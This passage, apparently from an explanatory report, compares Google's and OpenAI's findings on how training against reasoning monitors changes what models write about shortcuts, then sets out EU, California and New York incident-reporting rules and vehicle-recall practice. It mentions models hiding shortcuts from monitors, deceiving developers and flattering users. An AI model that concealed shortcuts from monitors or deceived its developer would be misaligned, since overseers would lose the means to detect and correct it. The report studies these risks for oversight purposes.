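Google's and OpenAI's results are compatible. In Google's run, the training put direct pressure on how the model wrote about shortcuts, whereas OpenAI found no clear sign that its graders had used the reasoning. Google also measured the specific behaviour that the pressure was likely to change, and compared what the model did with what it wrote. A general monitoring score might have missed some of that change.

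Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* says Google's stated policy for the model is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. The small run gives a reason for this policy, but it did not measure Argon's own reasoning, which needs separate tests.

### What the law requires after an incident

Three sets of rules specifically cover incidents involving the most advanced AI models. They give much more detail on when a developer must report an incident than on how it must test the repair.

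| Rules | First report due | Requirement to test again |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A new risk assessment if the incident undermines the case for the model's safety |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | No specific test |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | No specific test |

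The EU's code, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to a rule on re-verification. After a serious incident, signatories must report the chain of events, the root cause as far as they know it, and what they have done in response. If the incident gives them reason to think that the argument in their safety report on the model no longer holds, they must also update the report, which involves repeating the risk assessment and testing the model. The code does not set a required number of tests, confidence level or failure rate for the repaired model.

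California's law requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to follow what they published. A developer could therefore commit to a strict re-testing rule, but the law doesn't require one. The incident report to the state only has to give the date, a plain description, the reason the event counts as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

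Many faults in safety layers would not trigger a report. California's definition of a reportable incident covers events such as deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It would not normally cover a flattering chatbot or the accidental exposure of a model's reasoning to graders, even though that exposure could make later deception harder to notice. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed such exposures in their own publications.

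US vehicle law does not specify how many tests a software fix needs either. But NHTSA can ask a manufacturer how it developed and tested the fix, run its own comparison, and press for another recall if the first one fell short. NHTSA opened its Waymo query almost a year after the cars had received the update, and much of the evidence came from cameras on the school buses.
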